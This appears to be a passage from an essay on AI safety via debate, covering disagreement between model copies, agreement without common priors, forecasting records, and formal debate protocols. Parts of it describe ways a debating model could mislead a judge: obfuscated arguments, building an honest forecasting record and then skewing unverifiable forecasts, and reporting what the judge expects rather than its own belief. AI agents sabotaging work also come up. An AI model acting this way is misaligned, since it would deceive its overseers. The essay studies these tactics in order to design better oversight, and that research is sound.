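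Qian's study shows how strongly instructions can affect expressed disagreement. The models took turns replying to each other and labelled how far they agreed with the message they were answering. Each pair consisted of two copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, two different GPT-5.6 models, or two models from different developers (drawn from GPT-5.6 Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Inkling). For each turn, Qian told the model to seek common ground or to stress-test the other's position, or gave no instruction about tone. The table covers the two-member debates.

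| | Copies | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agreement, friendly instruction | 92.3% | 81.0% | 70.7% |
| Strong agreement, hostile instruction | 16.7% | 19.3% | 9.7% |
| Leaning disagreement, hostile instruction | 12.0% | 23.0% | 43.7% |
| Turns on which a model changed its answer | 4.1% | 5.2% | 4.8% |

Changing the instructions cut strong agreement between copies by more than 75 points, though their weights stayed the same. Under hostile instructions, copies mostly moved to qualified agreement, while models from different families were much more likely to disagree. But models from different families changed their answers about as rarely as copies did. Qian concludes that developers should give debaters different information or tools instead of relying on differences between models.

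These were discussions between peers about questions that have no correct answer, with no judge and no prize for winning, so the results don't show whether the extra disagreement between families would help a judge. The labels also apply to the other model's message rather than the survey question, so a model could accept a conclusion and still reject the reasons for it.

### What two copies leave unexposed

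If copies do share a prior, the debate can miss errors in it. Suppose the model's training text covered successful drugs much more fully than failed ones, so that both copies greatly overestimate the approval rate for new mechanisms. The zero-sum reward gives the copy arguing against approval a reason to expose this error, but it can do so only if it notices the error, and copies tend to overlook the same things.

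The copies may agree on the inflated rate and argue only about the trial. Their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement between independent sources, though a judge might take it as confirmation. Suppose a model is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions. If two independent models with this accuracy agree, the odds that they are right are 0.8² to 0.2², or 16 to 1, a probability of 94%. If the second model always repeats the first one's answer, the probability stays at 80%. If it repeats the answer nine times in ten and otherwise judges independently, agreement raises the probability only to 81%.

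Using models from different developers should help when their errors differ, but they may not. Konigsberg points out that overlapping training text is enough to make models tend to give similar outputs. Different models may also be unevenly matched, which self-play avoids. A practical compromise would be to have copies of one model debate, but ask models with different training for base rates before the debate starts. The judge would then at least see when the copies' shared prior was unusual.

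### Agreement without a common prior

Two recent lines of work drop the assumption of a common prior. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, studies groups of people and AI systems that start from different priors and must come to agree on several quantities. An earlier version, Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, gives the bound for two parties and one quantity. They need on the order of

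$$D + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2\delta^2}$$

messages, where *D* is the number of possible states of the world. In the first stage, the parties exchange messages that rule out possibilities, until their posteriors are ones that some common prior could have produced. They then adopt that prior and continue with Aaronson's method. The first stage accounts for the *D*, because they may have to distinguish a large share of the states before a suitable prior exists.

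Agreement can therefore take much more communication without a common prior. If 30 yes-or-no facts describe the state of the world, *D* is more than a billion, whereas Aaronson's bound does not depend on *D*. Nayebi also proves that a broad class of methods needs an amount of communication that grows with *D* multiplied by the distance between the priors. For parties with limited computing power, the time within which agreement is guaranteed grows exponentially with *D*. Even with a common prior and very loose requirements for agreement, imitating ideal Bayesians closely could take more steps than there are atoms in the universe.

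Nayebi assumes reliable messages and no adversary, and notes that strategic misreporting can only make agreement harder. Nayebi's framework includes AI safety via debate as a case where the two debaters must agree exactly, but under the 2018 debate rules they can disagree to the end and let the judge decide.

The result is also hard to apply to Alice and Bob, because the proof relies on each disagreement producing a message that surprises the listener and so rules something out. Each already knows the other's prior and all the other's evidence, so neither is surprised to hear Bob's 80% or Alice's 31%. They could repeat these figures forever without learning anything about the drug. A common prior can emerge from the first stage only if the parties still have new information about the world to give each other.

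Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) take a more practical approach in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*. Their example is a doctor and a predictive model that discuss one patient after another. The model has learned from far more patients, but the doctor can observe things missing from the data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day the two take turns stating predictions until their predictions are within ε of each other, and then they learn the outcome.

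Neither party needs a prior, but both must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. For example, of the drugs for which Alice has just said 31% and Bob replies 80%, 80% must win approval. The same must hold for every other pair of statements and for Alice's replies to Bob. If this holds exactly, on a fraction 1 − δ of days the parties agree within 1/(ε²δ) rounds, the same rate as Aaronson's.

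As in the reconciliation of two models, each correction lowers the average squared error. Every round in which the parties differ by more than ε lowers it by more than ε². If more than a fraction δ of conversations lasted *K* rounds, the average squared error would have fallen by about *K*δε². It started at no more than 1, so *K* cannot be much larger than 1/(δε²).

Alice cannot keep saying 31% in these conversations and stay calibrated. If she gave that reply whenever Bob said 80%, and 80% of the drugs won approval, her forecasts would be 49 points too low on average. She has to move towards 80% or find a way to tell which of the drugs will fail.

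Unlike Aaronson's result, this one connects agreement to accuracy, because the procedure includes the outcomes. Collina and colleagues prove that the final predictions have a lower squared error than either party's first predictions, and that longer conversations reduce the error more. They also show how to make any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, regardless of the other party.

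The procedure still requires cooperation, since the guarantee requires both parties to be calibrated. A debater that says 80% because the judge likes high numbers will not be calibrated unless its reward depends on outcomes. The guarantee also requires a long series of cases whose outcomes the parties learn. Collina and colleagues extend it to a single conversation, but only for Bayesians who share a correct prior.

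Without outcomes, agreement cannot show that a prior is right. If Alice and Bob both start from 10%, they agree on 31% as soon as they have read the trial. They would still agree on 31% if half of all drugs with this mechanism won approval, which would make the right answer 80%.

### Where differing priors come from

The economist Robin Hanson asks whether rational people can have different priors at all once they consider how they came to have them. Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, imagines each person's views from before they knew which priors anyone would receive. These views form a "pre-prior", which covers both events in the world and the process that gives people their priors. Hanson proposes a condition called pre-rationality. If $q_i$ is person *i*'s pre-prior and $p_i$ their actual prior, then for every event *E*,

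$$q_i(E \mid p_1, \dots, p_N) = p_i(E)$$

In words, someone who began with the pre-prior and then learned which priors everyone had received would end up with their own prior. Alice must therefore treat her own prior differently from Bob's. She must believe that hers would have been different only if the drug's chances had been different, and that once she knows hers, learning Bob's gives her no further information about the drug.

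Suppose Alice thinks chance decided who started from 10% and who from 50%. By the condition, the probability of approval is 10% if she received the low prior and Bob the high one, and 50% if the priors were swapped. But if chance assigned the priors, swapping them can't affect the drug, so the two probabilities should be equal. She has to give up either her belief that chance assigned the priors or the difference between them. Hanson's example is two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Neither can attribute the disagreement to genes, because a gene for expecting an infinite universe is no more likely to be inherited in an infinite universe than in a finite one.

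In *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, Hanson argues that a person with an unusual prior must believe, in his summary, that "my prior had special origins". The origins of a prior are easier to investigate in AI debaters than in people. If two models' priors differ because their training began from different random numbers, neither model can claim that its numbers depended on this drug's chances. The same goes for copies that differ only because a developer assigned them sides. *Hansonian Pre-Rationality* gives the similar example of a drunk programmer setting the parameter for an AI's optimism. If Bob's prior is higher because his training text included more recent approvals, he has a reason to trust it, but the difference then comes from hidden evidence rather than from priors.

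Pre-rationality is a demanding condition, and people can reject it because they fear it would lead to the widespread scepticism that Schoenfield warns about. The argument is also better at removing a reason for confidence in one's prior than at choosing a replacement. If Alice and Bob both accept that chance gave them their priors, they should adopt a common one, but Hanson's condition doesn't determine whether it should be 10%, 50% or something between.

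It does give the judge a useful question to ask each debater: would your prior have been different if drugs like this one had succeeded more or less often? If Bob can show that his would have been, because he took it from a record of similar drugs, the judge can examine that record. If neither debater can show this, the origins of their priors give the judge no reason to favour either one.

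## Forecasting records as a reason to trust a debater's prior

A judge who cannot find out where a debater's prior came from can still check how its earlier probabilities turned out. Most people trust weather forecasts on this basis, without understanding the methods behind them. Suppose Bob has forecast several hundred drug approvals. He could argue as follows:

1. His past probabilities scored well.
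2. The question about this drug is of the same kind as those past questions.
3. He reached his prior of 50% in the same way as he reached those probabilities.
4. So his prior deserves more weight than that of someone with a worse record or none.

A debater's forecasting record would help most when the evidence behind its prior is hidden from the judge, since a good record would let the judge tell a well-founded hunch from a made-up number.

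### Calibration and resolution

Anyone who knows the base rate can be well calibrated, so good calibration is not enough to establish the first premise. Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, imagine a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster says 100% before each wet day and 0% before each dry one, and another says 50% every day. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the first helps someone decide when to carry an umbrella. Their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, respectively.

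The Brier score separates them because it also rewards resolution, which is how well a forecaster sorts likely events from unlikely ones. Group the questions by the probability *f* that the forecaster gave. Let $w_f$ be a group's share of all the questions, $\bar y_f$ the fraction of the group on which the event happened, and $\bar y$ the fraction for all questions. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_f w_f (f - \bar y_f)^2 \; - \; \sum_f w_f (\bar y_f - \bar y)^2 \; + \; \bar y (1 - \bar y)$$

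The first sum is the calibration error and the second is the resolution. The last term is the score of a forecaster who always predicts the overall base rate. For the 2,000 drug candidates used earlier to compare Alice's and Bob's models, that term is 0.090.

| | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's original model | 0 | 0 | 0.090 |
| Bob's model | 0.0005 | 0.0107 | 0.080 |

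Bob's model is slightly miscalibrated, since regulators approved only 44% of the candidates it gave a 50% chance. It still has the better score because it identifies which drugs are more likely to succeed.

A judge can correct poor calibration by treating Bob's next 50% as 44%. Foster and Hart prove that if someone replaces each forecast with how often the event happened on earlier occasions when the forecaster gave the same number, the Brier score falls in the long run by the calibration error. No such correction could add resolution to Alice's model, because the model gives every drug the same probability.

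The scoring rule can also affect which forecaster ranks higher. Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, show that every proper scoring rule splits in this way, and that forecasts calibrated by the Brier score are calibrated by every bounded proper rule. But they also construct two perfectly calibrated forecasters, one of whom does at least as well as the other on the Brier score but worse on the spherical score, another proper rule. The judge should therefore choose the rule before either debater has seen the results.

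### How many questions it takes

Suppose regulators approve 20% of the drugs in some class, and that Alice gives each of them 10% and Bob gives each of them 50%. Under the logarithmic rule, with natural logarithms, Alice's expected advantage per drug, in units called nats, is

$$0.2 \ln\frac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.8 \ln\frac{0.9}{0.5} \approx -0.32 + 0.47 = 0.15$$

Over 20 drugs, this comes to about 3 nats, or a Bayes factor of about 20. If regulators approve exactly 4 of the 20, those results are 19 times as probable on Alice's forecasts as on Bob's.

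However, the result for twenty drugs depends heavily on chance. Each additional approval multiplies the odds in Bob's favour by 9, so Alice leads by a factor of only 2 with five approvals, but Bob leads by a factor of 4 with six. About one sample in five would have six or more approvals. With 100 drugs, Bob would still come out ahead in about 6% of samples.

Alice can also win this comparison with a wrong prior. The real rate is twice her figure, so after a trial with a Bayes factor of 4, the correct probability of approval would be 50%, while hers would be 31%. A judge who has 20 results from the right class would do better to use the frequency in that class than either debater's number. Forecasting records matter more when the judge has no such class and must rely on a forecaster's judgment, but then the records have to come from other kinds of questions.

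Telling which of two forecasters is better takes far more cases when the events are rare. Suppose one in 1,000 AI research agents sabotages its company's work, and Alice puts the risk at 0.1% while Bob puts it at 1%. Alice's expected advantage in log score is only 0.0067 nats per agent, so it takes about 450 agents for the evidence to favour her by a factor of 20. If the real risk and both estimates were ten times smaller, it would take about 4,500. These figures assume the cases are independent, and 450 copies of one agent would be much closer to a single case than to 450 independent ones.

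### Passing a test without knowing anything

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster can be calibrated while knowing nothing about the subject. It treats forecasting as a game against Nature, which chooses the data. Nature can always defeat a forecaster who follows a fixed rule, with the same argument that Putnam used against computable predictors. But a forecaster who randomises can make the stated probabilities match the observed frequencies as closely as they like, whatever Nature does.

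One simple method is to track, for each percentage, whether it has rained more or less often than forecast. Unless some percentage has been exactly right, two neighbouring percentages, say 40% and 41%, will have errors in opposite directions, with too much rain on the 40% days and too little on the 41% days. The forecaster picks one of the two at random. If it rains, the error grows if the forecaster picked 40% and shrinks if the forecaster picked 41%, and a dry day does the reverse. With the right probability of picking each, the expected changes nearly cancel, so the errors stay small compared with the number of days. A developer who trained a model on calibration alone would reward this method as much as real expertise.

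Harder tests of the same sort do not solve the problem. *Any Inspection is Manipulable* (Lehrer, 2001) showed that a forecaster can pass infinitely many calibration tests at once if the tests form a list that the forecaster knows. Alvaro Sandroni and Wojciech Olszewski extended the result to any test that ends in finite time and that a forecaster who knew the true probabilities would almost certainly pass.

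The tallying method depends on learning each outcome before making the next forecast, so a judge can block it by collecting all the forecasts first. The judge could also use the Brier score, as Foster and Hart recommend. But no fixed score shows that someone is an expert. Even a perfect forecaster scores 0.25 on questions as unpredictable as a coin toss, so the judge also needs to know how someone else scored on the same questions.

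### Testing rivals against each other

Debate always provides a second forecaster, and comparing two forecasters is much safer than testing one. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, proved that a simple test based on reputation can identify which of two experts knows the true probabilities. The test needs a fixed number of observations, which depends on how reliable it has to be, and the tester needs no opinion about the subject.

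The likelihood ratio shows why bluffing fails. Suppose Alice knows that an event has probability *p* and Bob says *q*. If the event happens, Bob's standing relative to Alice changes by a factor of *q*/*p*, and otherwise by (1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*). The average factor is

$$p \times \frac{q}{p} + (1-p) \times \frac{1-q}{1-p} = q + (1 - q) = 1$$

Bob cannot expect to gain on her, whatever he forecasts and however he adapts to past results. The probability that his forecasts ever lead hers by a factor of 20 is at most 1 in 20. *A Cardinal Comparison of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2019) derives essentially this ratio from general requirements for comparing two forecasters.

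Bob can avoid falling behind Alice by giving nearly the same forecasts. The result in *On Comparison Of Experts* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) is therefore that either the test identifies the informed expert or the two experts' forecasts are close. If the forecasts are close, it matters little which expert the judge believes.

*Testing Multiple Forecasters* (Feinberg and Stewart, 2008) proposes a different comparison, called cross-calibration, which checks each forecaster's calibration separately for every combination of forecasts. For instance, the judge counts how many drugs won approval among those to which Alice gave 10% and Bob gave 50%. If half did, Alice fails, even if her 10% forecasts are calibrated over all drugs. A forecaster who knows the true probabilities will pass no matter what the others forecast, and one who does not will fail except in a set of cases that is small in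 a technical sense.

These guarantees are about finding an expert who knows the true probabilities, and a debate may have no such expert. The likelihood ratio will still favor one debater, as it favored Alice when the rate was 20%. If only one debater has a record, the judge can test it against the judge's own prior. *Nonmanipulable Bayesian Testing* (Stewart, 2009) shows that this kind of test can usually detect an uninformed forecaster. It makes sense for a judge who trusts that prior, but in the drug dispute the judge's prior is also in doubt.

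### AI forecasters in late 2026

AI systems now have forecasting records comparable to those of the best human forecasters. In the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest, forecasters make predictions on a new batch of topical questions every week (Metaculus, 2026). The season that ended in September 2026 was the first that an AI won. The Hindustan Times article *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems finished first, second and fifth.

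Metaculus also runs a more controlled comparison between teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by an average of 0.26 points per question (p = 0.935). In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20.03 points. A point on a yes-or-no question is a hundredth of a nat, so the bots' deficit in 2025 was larger than Bob's expected deficit to Alice in the 20% example. If the 0.26-point gap is real, it would take more than 1,000 questions to favour the professionals by a factor of 20.

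These records belong to particular systems. Wilson found that a team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, and that four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, says that the best forecasters are usually specialised systems from startups, about six months ahead of general models such as ChatGPT and Claude. A debater built on a general model, without search tools and with only one attempt at each question, can't be credited with the record of a bot that has search tools and many attempts.

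Luck also affects forecasting records. The Cup has only about fifty questions a season, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, and *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), from the forecasting newsletter Telling the Future, compares tournament places to exhibition results. If a developer picks the best of several hundred models, that model's record will partly reflect good luck. Metaculus guarded against this in its spring comparison by choosing the ten bots on one set of questions and scoring them against the professionals on another (Wilson, 2026, *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone*). A judge should likewise ask for a debater's record on questions that weren't used to select it.

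### Whether forecasting skill carries over

The second premise, that the new question is like the old ones, is much weaker. Nearly all these records come from questions that could be settled within months, and Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast*, objects to drawing broad conclusions from the records for this reason. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a commercial interest, and the large lead over AI that it cites for Metaculus's professionals has since disappeared. But its point about short-term questions still holds.

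Some evidence suggests that forecasting skill lasts over longer periods. The Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues in which superforecasters, the most accurate forecasters in large tournaments, distinguished what would happen from what would not 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters did 60 days ahead. So accuracy declines with distance, but good forecasters can keep their advantage for most of a year. This is useful for the drug example but is of little help with a question about 2050. Astral Codex Ten mentions one study of forecasts over 25 years, but it tested only people.

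Skill may not carry over to a different type of question. Astral Codex Ten reported in a November post that, roughly a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Its July 2026 publication, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, concluded that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters on ordinary questions, although the institute had last collected the superforecasters' predictions in 2024. Even within one subject, accuracy can depend on how close the question is, and debaters are likely to argue about close questions. When frontier models predicted the results of a sports tournament in 2026, their accuracy collapsed on the most evenly matched fixtures, about which they had the most information.

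The clearest case of forecasting skill failing to transfer is AI progress itself. Astral Codex Ten reports that the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In summer 2026 they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, before the end of the year, and it did. One explanation is that the forecasters are making a single mistake. If progress in general is faster than they expect, dozens of forecasts fail together and should count as closer to one error than to dozens. The other explanation is that successful forecasters' usual method, adjusting a historical base rate slightly, works badly in this field, and that people who reason from general ideas about scaling do better.

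The second explanation should worry anyone who relies on the track-record argument. A debater could earn an excellent record by quoting base rates for elections and drug approvals, then use the same method on a question about AI, where it fails. All of Bob's premises might seem to hold, since his scores are good and his method hasn't changed. Only someone who already knew that base rates work badly for AI would see that the new question was different in kind.

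Deciding which past questions are similar is a choice of reference class. Suppose Bob has outscored Alice by 0.03 nats per question over 400 drug decisions, which adds up to 12 nats and a factor of more than 100,000 in his favour. But on the 12 decisions about drugs with new mechanisms, Alice outscored Bob by 0.15 nats per question, for a factor of 6 in her favour. The present drug has a new mechanism. Alice will say that only the 12 count, and Bob will say that 12 are too few to mean anything, so they still disagree about the reference class, now for forecasting records instead of drugs.

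Appealing to a forecasting record does bring some new data. A judge can measure how well many other forecasters' scores on ordinary drugs predicted their scores on new mechanisms. If the relationship is strong, Bob's 388 other decisions deserve a lot of weight. People can also create outcomes that wouldn't otherwise exist. The Forecasting Research Institute is testing causal forecasts in Freeciv, a computer strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and observe the result. Startups rerun old questions with only the information available at the time. For long-term questions, Astral Codex Ten suggests an ideal version in which an AI that knows nothing of recent decades tries to predict them. None of these methods can show that skill carries over to questions that never resolve, because forecasts on those questions can't be scored.

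Engineers and volcanologists already have to act on forecasts of this sort. In the Classical Model, a procedure scientists used throughout the long eruption on Montserrat, experts first answer test questions from their own field whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. The organisers then weight each expert's forecasts by how calibrated and informative that expert's test answers were. By one count, 49 studies using the procedure had involved 530 experts and 580 test questions, or about 12 questions per study. A judge could test debaters the same way, choosing the questions before hearing the debate. That would stop Alice and Bob from picking convenient ones, though the judge's own view of which questions are similar to the debated one would still decide the result.

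The third premise, that Bob reached this prior as he reached the others, is harder to rely on when the debaters are AIs. A model that can tell which questions will resolve could forecast honestly on those to build a reputation, then skew its probability on a question nobody will ever be able to check. Its record would look the same whether or not it did this. The judge can reduce this risk by hiding which questions will count, but a question such as whether an AI agent would ever sabotage its company is hard to disguise as an ordinary one.

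### Two copies with one record

In self-play, a forecasting record gives no reason to trust one debater's prior over the other's. The debaters are copies of one model and share the same past forecasts, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1, however many questions have resolved.

The shared record still supports whatever probability the model gives when it has no side to defend, because the forecasts in the record were made under the same conditions. Suppose the model puts the prior for this drug at 15% before the debate, and then one copy defends 10% and the other 50%. The record supports the 15% but neither of the copies' figures. This is another reason to ask for the model's number before assigning sides, and a copy that departs from that number should give evidence for the change.

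A developer can treat the two rules that the copies defend as the rival experts and score those, as in disputes over reference classes. This makes more sense than giving the copies separate records by having each forecast past drugs from its assigned side. A copy that always argues for approval would give high probabilities to drugs that failed, so its poor scores would reflect its instruction rather than its prior.

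The judge can also compare the model's record with their own. If the model has clearly outscored the judge on questions that both sides accept as similar, the judge has a reason to move towards 15%, whichever copy argues better. With the trial's Bayes factor of 4, a 15% prior gives a 41% chance of approval. The copies could then spend the debate on whether the factor is 4, which the judge can check against the trial data.

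## What formal debate protocols do with a contested prior

Forecasting records and reconciled models both depend on observed outcomes. The formal theory of debate instead measures debaters against human judgment. This lets theorists prove that honesty is a winning strategy under certain rules, but it also fixes in advance what counts as a correct prior.

### Human judgment as an oracle

Theorists represent human judgment by a judgment oracle, a function that takes any small question and returns yes or no. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024) treats a complicated task as a written plan in which some steps require an answer from the oracle. For example, a plan for reviewing the research on whether caffeine helps students learn includes the question of whether a particular study has a clear methodological flaw. The correct answer to the task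 is whatever the plan produces when the oracle answers all its questions.

The debaters consult the oracle by predicting what people would say, and they are free to lie about their predictions. The judge consults it by asking actual people. This makes sense for training, because developers want decisions that people would endorse, but they have to pay for every real human answer.

In the drug dispute, the debaters agree on the trial's Bayes factor of 4, so the plan's only query to the oracle is whether the drug's prior is above 20%. If the answer is yes, the plan concludes that approval is more likely than not. If the oracle bases the prior on all candidates, the correct answer is no, and Alice is right. If it bases the prior on candidates with the same mechanism, the correct answer is yes, and Bob is right. The theorems hold for both oracles, and neither oracle depends on what regulators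 later decide.

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow a random oracle, which amounts to asking a randomly chosen person. Suppose 60% of raters would start from the mechanism class. If a plan relies on one rater, its answer will favour approval 60% of the time. On the standard definition, a plan decides a question only if it gives the right answer more than two thirds of the time, so this plan doesn't decide the question. If a plan instead uses the majority view of 101 raters, its answer will favour approval about 98% of the time. The question then has a correct answer, but that answer is the majority's opinion about reference classes.

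### Flaws that nobody can find

In the prime-counting debate, Bob could always say which half of the range Alice had miscounted. He could do this because the 2018 proof assumed that debaters have unlimited computing power. Real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without being able to find the error. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in *Debate update* (2020).

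Their simplest illustration is RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it has smaller factors but does not reveal them. A dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there is no prime factor below some number X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an honest opponent can't say which without making substantial progress toward factoring the number. Splitting the ranges further does not help, because the small range that the judge finally checks almost certainly contains no factor, and the dishonest debater's last claim is then true.

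Barnes and Christiano think a judge might learn to distrust this argument, but they found subtler ones in physics debates between people. The dishonest debater picks a sub-claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50% likely if it is wrong, and repeats this many times. Either they end up defending something true, or they collect enough false assumptions to support a false answer. Honest arguments can look much the same. The researchers mapped less than half of two honest arguments and had already found about 30 parts in each, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a part to side with the honest debater.

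The problem also affects priors that a debater cannot trace to anything it could quote. Barnes and Christiano distinguish knowledge that comes from step-by-step reasoning, which debate is designed to check, from knowledge that comes from generalising over data. A debater may need a very long argument to justify a prior of the second kind, and the judge cannot easily tell that argument from an obfuscated one.

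### Doubly-efficient debate

The 2024 protocol avoids the problem by giving up recursion. In its simplest version, Alice writes out every step of her argument, Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. If the task takes *T* steps, an honest debater needs time roughly proportional to *T* log *T*, while the number of questions for human judges stays constant however long the argument is. The drawback is that Alice must write out an argument that a person with enough time could check completely.

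With a random oracle, small errors in many steps could add up to a wrong conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require that the plan *M* not magnify them much. If *O* and *O′* are two oracles, then for some modest constant *K*,

$$\sup_x \left| P[M^{O}(x)=1] - P[M^{O'}(x)=1] \right| < K \, \sup_z \left| P[O(z)=1] - P[O'(z)=1] \right|$$

The requirement is that if no answer's probability changes by more than a given amount, the probability of a final yes changes by less than *K* times that amount. Averaging a population's answers to a yes-or-no question easily meets this requirement, but asking whether the number of yes answers is odd does not, because one mistaken answer reverses the result. The number of human judgments grows with *K*².

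A plan that depends on a single prior passes with a *K* only slightly above 1, because its conclusion is exactly as variable as the answer about that prior. If Alice says that 70% of raters would start from all candidates, Bob can stop the debate there. The judge then polls raters, and Alice wins if the share is close enough to 70%. With the constants in the published protocol, the poll would need about 20 million answers even for a *K* of 1, so the theorem is a guide to how the number of answers needed grows, but nobody could run the procedure as written.

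### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, announced a way to bring recursion back. A later version of the work, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, corrects an error in the main theorem. The two debaters have different jobs:

1. Alice, the prover, answers the question. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that the answer is yes.
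2. Alice breaks the question into sub-claims.
3. Bob assigns probabilities to the sub-claims.
4. Alice picks one sub-claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat the process on that sub-claim until they reach a question small enough for the judge.

Alice earns a reward when Bob's new probabilities conflict with the one he gave in the previous round, provided she predicted the direction of the conflict. In the last round, the judge's answer replaces Bob's new probabilities. Later rounds carry larger rewards so that an honest Alice who catches Bob in a conflict only in a late round still ends with a net gain.

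Bob no longer has to find the flaw. If one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which, he gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice will probably pick a true one, on which he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw the same way in the next round, he will be off by about 1 point. She gains almost nothing, because she cannot point to a probability that is badly wrong.

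Bob could defeat an honest Alice with the same tactic, by shading his probabilities for many true sub-claims slightly downward. To protect her, the theorem requires her argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, when the answers to its sub-claims are random and each is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, however the errors are correlated. The corrected theorem uses each sub-claim's overall probability of error here, where the faulty version used conditional probabilities.

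Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to the question of whether most of the scientific literature supports a drug. If two thirds of studies favour it, the majority is overturned when a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones, are wrong. Choosing that quarter at random gives each favourable study a 25% chance of being wrong but reverses the conclusion every time, so ρ is 4.

If Alice is honest, has a stable argument, and can answer every sub-claim in it, her expected reward after *d* rounds is at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$, whatever Bob does. If she is sometimes dishonest, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward to about that amount times the fraction of questions she answers correctly. His strategy needs compute comparable to hers as long as each step has few sub-claims. These guarantees hold only on average, so the judge may still be misled on a particular question.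 Bob's strategy also depends on Alice's, so the paper recommends updating Bob several times in training for each update to Alice.

Stability is needed only for accepting true arguments. A false argument loses on average whether or not it is stable, but a true argument also loses on average if Alice can't find a stable version of it. Barnes objected, in a comment on the 2025 announcement, that the original problem was telling long correct arguments from obfuscated ones, and that rejecting both does not solve it.

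In a dispute over priors, Bob's probabilities are again forecasts of the judge's answer. If the last question is whether the drug's prior is above 20%, and Bob knows that the judge's prior is 10%, he should report a probability of zero, even if his own prior is 50%.

### Testing an argument for sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer protocol that guarantees more and is simpler to run. Alice breaks her claim into sub-claims and answers each. Bob then either shows that her conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the sub-claims, in which case she loses at once, or picks a sub-claim to pursue. The judge answers the last sub-claim.

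Their example is a claim that counts as true if most of the published papers in a field are correct and support it. If Alice says that two thirds of the papers are correct and support the claim, Bob does not have to read them all. For her to be wrong about the majority, she must be wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts in favour. Checking one of these at random therefore catches her with a probability of at least 1/4. If she says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn the majority, and Bob would have to check all 50.

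| Papers Alice counts in favour, out of 99 | Errors needed to overturn the majority | Sensitivity | Chance that one check catches a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | at least 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 9.2 | at least 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 3.9 | at least 26% |
| 99 | 50 | 2.0 | at least 51% |

The measure of sensitivity is called fractional block sensitivity, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that it is the same thing as their stability number ρ. To calculate it, Bob looks for every set *B* of sub-claims whose answers, if all reversed together, would change the conclusion. He gives each sub-claim *i* a weight $t_i$ and finds

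$$\min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{such that } t_i \ge 0 \text{ and } \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every such } B$$

If this minimum exceeds an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses. Otherwise Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting all her false answers would change it, so those answers form one of the sets *B* and have a total weight of at least 1. The weights of all the sub-claims add up to at most ρ, so Bob picks a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ.

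Over *d* levels, a false claim loses with probability at least $1/\rho^d$. With a limit of $\rho = 4$ and three levels, that minimum is 1 in 64, and about 190 repetitions would catch a false claim 95% of the time. If each level had 99 sub-claims, a complete search would cover almost a million sub-claims.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each individual question. If Alice is honest and has a suitable argument, she wins whatever Bob does. An honest Bob only has to follow the rules and understand the structure of Alice's argument, however she plays. He doesn't need to know which of her answers are wrong.

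### A single decisive prior and many small ones

Under the definition of sensitivity, a conclusion that depends entirely on a disputed prior passes the test. Suppose Alice's case against approval depends only on the sub-claim that the drug's prior is below 20%. Every set of reversals that changes her conclusion includes this sub-claim, so Bob can give it a weight of 1 and everything else a weight of 0. The sensitivity is then 1, the lowest possible for any conclusion that can change. Her argument passes, Bob picks the disputed prior with certainty, and the judge decides whether it is below 20%. Alice wins every time if the judge starts from 10% and loses every time if the judge starts from 50%.

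This finds the crux efficiently but doesn't resolve it, because once the debaters have brought the judge to the one question that matters, the rules include no step for checking the judge's answer. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* lists good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments as separate requirements. A judge with a bad prior fails the human input requirement even if the protocol solves obfuscated arguments.

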